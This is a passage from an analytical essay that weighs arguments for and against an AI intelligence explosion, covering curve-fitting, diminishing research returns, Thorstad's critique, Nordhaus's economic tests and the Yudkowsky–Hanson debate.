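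The curves' growth rates diverge sooner than their levels. At year 2 the hyperbola is growing by 12.5% a year, the exponential by 10% and the S-curve by 9%. But a growth rate is harder to measure than a level because it depends on the difference between two uncertain measurements.

World population has turned out to resemble the S-curve. It was about 3 billion in 1960 and is expected to peak at about 3.4 times that.

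A longer population record gives the extrapolation only limited support. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko refitted the curve with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that population first grew exponentially, then gradually sped up, and became hyperbolic only around 1700, with an extrapolated singularity in 2030. The hyperbola therefore described less than three centuries of growth well, rather than two thousand years. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust von Foerster's formula and finds that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the power is 1.17 instead of 0.99.

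### Extending a trend and modelling a mechanism

A forecaster can extend a trend by fitting a curve to past levels and reading off the date of the singularity, or model a mechanism by estimating how strongly each part of a feedback loop affects the next and calculating where the loop leads. Kurzweil's graphs of computer speed mostly extend trends. The models that compare λ with β describe a mechanism, though they use past trends to estimate its strength. Von Foerster also had a plausible mechanism, but he inferred its strength from the curve fit and assumed it would stay constant.

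The table of three curves is an objection to extending trends. The objection does not apply to a forecast based on independent evidence about the mechanism, such as an experiment that measures how much faster a team works with better AI.

Most critics of Kurzweil have challenged the trend. The physicist Theodore Modis argues that rapid growth usually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2024), cites Modis on this point and adds the example of world population. This is a good reason not to assume that growth will last, but it doesn't show when growth will slow. An S-curve with a ceiling of 300 instead of 3 would follow the exponential closely until it had grown more than tenfold.

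Birchenall makes a similar point about changing conditions. Someone in 200 BCE who extended the population trend since farming began would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He is equally cautious about AI, where current progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves offered a reason for the slowdown, which they called the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, they argued, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theory they need to go further. They thought that human-level AI would require a scientific understanding of human thought, and that this was a long way off. Developers have since made most of their progress without one, by training large networks on large amounts of data. The brake may be real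 for brain science, and it could matter again for AI if further progress required people or AIs to understand how those networks work.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a mechanism but supported it with very little data. His "proportionality thesis" says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he argued that the fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough to separate designing a computer from designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one point on the curve, taken from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both replies are convincing, so the example hardly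 supports the thesis, though the thesis could still be true.

### Thorstad's case against the mechanism

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI might approach the human level. He rejects only the claims about growth, specifically the strong claim that growth will keep accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says weaker claims about economic growth deserve serious consideration.

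Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas get harder to find. Each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. The remaining fish are harder to catch, even for better fishermen.

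He argues that even a slow rise in difficulty becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. But the number of researchers also compounds. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 12% more work than the last, the rate that chip research implies. After 20 doublings, the next one takes about 10 times as much work as the first, while the same computers can run a million times as many researchers. So rising difficulty alone doesn't determine the outcome, which again depends on r.

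Thorstad's second argument, as he summarises it, is that a single bottleneck would "halt" an intelligence explosion. But his example, a case of Amdahl's law in which nine tenths of an algorithm can run faster, only limits the speed-up to tenfold, and AI research at ten times its present pace would be a historic change. The objection is therefore much stronger against an asymptote than against a few years of very rapid progress.

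Thorstad also criticises the data behind Bostrom's fastest model, in which recalcitrance is 1/I, so that improvement gets easier in proportion to intelligence. If optimization power also grows in proportion to intelligence, the growth exponent is 2. Bostrom inferred the falling recalcitrance from computers that doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold rise in effort. He concludes that recalcitrance has been increasing, and that Bostrom's model would then not even give exponential growth.

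The objection is correct, but its conclusion doesn't follow, because Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit of improvement, not one more doubling. Research effort rose 18-fold while the number of transistors on a chip rose about 33 million-fold, so each additional unit took nearly two million times less effort. If computing power stands in for intelligence, the corrected growth exponent is about 1.83 instead of 2, and the curve still has an asymptote.

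Thorstad's case therefore depends heavily on his last argument, that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved at best linearly. If intelligence had kept pace with transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad reasonably asks what that could mean.

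Part of the pattern comes from the scales, since Elo ratings are logarithmic. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, though a longer horizon is not the same as greater intelligence.

More importantly, the loop can run on more researchers instead of smarter ones, as in Ord's labour explosion. If each doubling of chip density takes 12% more research than the last, progress in chips accelerates as long as each doubling adds more than 12% to the research that AI does. Twice the computing power might make an AI only a few points more intelligent, but its owner could use that power to run twice as many copies, which would add 52% to the research if λ = 0.6. So Thorstad's argument weakens the case for an explosion of intelligence more than the case for an explosion of research labour. His argument also assumes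 nothing about chips reaching physical limits, which he raises separately and which would change the 12%.

His remaining argument is that such growth is so unusual that only very strong evidence should persuade anyone to expect it. He is right that showing it to be possible isn't enough. But how unusual it is depends on the comparison, and defenders and critics choose different ones.

### Signs in the economy

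The economist William Nordhaus suggested in 2021 that an approaching singularity should be visible in economic statistics. In his model, growth explodes if computers and software can easily replace other inputs. As the singularity approaches, productivity growth should speed up, and a rising share of income should go to capital, increasingly in the form of information technology. Capital's share had been rising, but productivity growth had not been speeding up, so he concluded that the singularity was not near.

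His tests are useful because they could have come out the other way. They also examine the mechanism, by looking for the effects of easy substitution, rather than just extending a line. But they cover whole economies, and an acceleration inside a few AI companies could become large before it appeared in national productivity figures. His data also predate ChatGPT. His negative result in 2021 therefore gives little evidence about whether a software loop could begin in a laboratory, though it is evidence against the claim that computers had already started such an acceleration in the wider economy.

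### Limits that are far away

Defenders can accept that every real curve flattens and still expect an intelligence explosion. Sandberg and Ord both argue that an equation with an asymptote can describe growth well over a wide range before it fails. World population supports this only partly. The hyperbola was the better forecast for decades after 1960, but the range was not wide, since population grew less than tenfold between about 1700, when Yakovenko's hyperbolic phase begins, and 1993.

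The height of the ceiling is what matters in practice. Suppose an AI's level, y, starts at 1, the human level, and rises at a rate of 0.1 × y² × (1 − y/M) per year, where M is the ceiling. Without a ceiling, it would reach 2 after five years and infinity after ten.

- If M is 1,000, the AI passes 500 shortly after year 10, about 25 days later than it would without a ceiling.
- If M is 3, it takes 9.6 years just to reach 2, and it never reaches 3.

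In the first case, the objection that infinity is impossible would be correct but would hardly matter. In the second, the ceiling is the most important fact about the curve.

The limit on speed of thought may be very high. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and that each operation in the brain gives off about a million times as much heat as physics requires. He concluded that thinking at least a million times as fast as ours should be physically possible. But nobody has a similar calculation for how good a mind's ideas could be, and fast thinkers would still have to wait for experiments.

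This reply answers the objection from physical limits but not the one from diminishing returns, because research can become too slow to matter long before it reaches any limit.

### Curves made by unchanged minds

Another weakness of the evidence from past research, central to Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, is that the researchers' brains hardly changed. Researchers could use a discovery to build better tools, but not to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve how those neurons process information. An AI might be able to do the equivalent of all three. Yudkowsky called the gains from this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and thought they could break any trend that human researchers had produced.

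He compared the problem with a criticism that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Governments had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When they tried to lower unemployment by accepting more inflation, people came to expect the inflation and changed their behaviour, and the relationship no longer held. Lucas concluded that economists should model the behaviour that produces a pattern, because a new policy can change the pattern.

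Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law. He once asked Kurzweil why his graph continued on the same trend after computers had a billion times the power of a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because faster engineers should break the trend, as in his recursive Moore's Law. For minds that ran a million times as fast as ours, the period from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing would take about 21 hours, so it would be odd if they still needed 18 months to design the next chip.

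He thought a good model should explain all of his examples at once, and that picking the one that looks most like AI was a mistake. Among them, exponentially more computing power gives a chess program steady gains in rating, while exponentially more scientific papers may bring only constant progress. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take evolution ten times as long as getting to *Homo erectus*. He didn't claim that the examples supported one particular curve.

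Hanson drew the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. In 2008 posts that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson recommended the "outside view", which means comparing a new case with similar past cases and ignoring the details that seem to make it special. Experiments have shown that people who plan a project in detail tend to be too optimistic about when they will finish, and predict better if they ask how long similar projects took. Hanson also warned against inventing new concepts for a distant future where nobody can test them. He wanted new concepts to prove useful on familiar problems first.

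His own comparison was with the jumps in growth he had studied in 1998: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. These had come with little warning. He judged from the intervals between them that another jump might already be due and would be well overdue within a century. He thought the transition would take a few years at most.

This partly answers Yudkowsky, because two of the four changes were changes in minds. After brains arrived, and again after human brains did, growth continued for a long period at a higher but roughly steady rate, with nothing like an asymptote. But evolution made those brains, and they could not redesign themselves, so they lacked the feature Yudkowsky thought decisive.

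Another problem with the outside view is that people disagree about which past cases are similar. Hanson chose farming and industry, and Kurzweil chose Moore's law. Another writer chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. The experiments on planning involve projects much like earlier ones, such as Christmas shopping, but AI that does its own research is much less similar to farming.

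Yudkowsky admitted that his alternative model made only vague, qualitative predictions, mainly that growth would be much faster than Hanson's curves suggested. Lucas's criticism removes some of the evidence against an explosion but provides no evidence for one, because a change in underlying conditions can break a trend in either direction. New kinds of researchers could push growth above its trend, but world population fell below its trend when people began to want smaller families.

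It also applies to the recent estimates of r, since those come from human research, but it doesn't affect both parts of r equally. The rate at which ideas get harder to find, β, depends mostly on the problem, as Thorstad says of his fish, so it should carry over fairly well when AI takes over the work. How much additional researchers help, λ, depends on the researchers. Trammell's points about shared knowledge and shared blind spots suggest that λ could be higher or lower for copies of an AI than for a human team.
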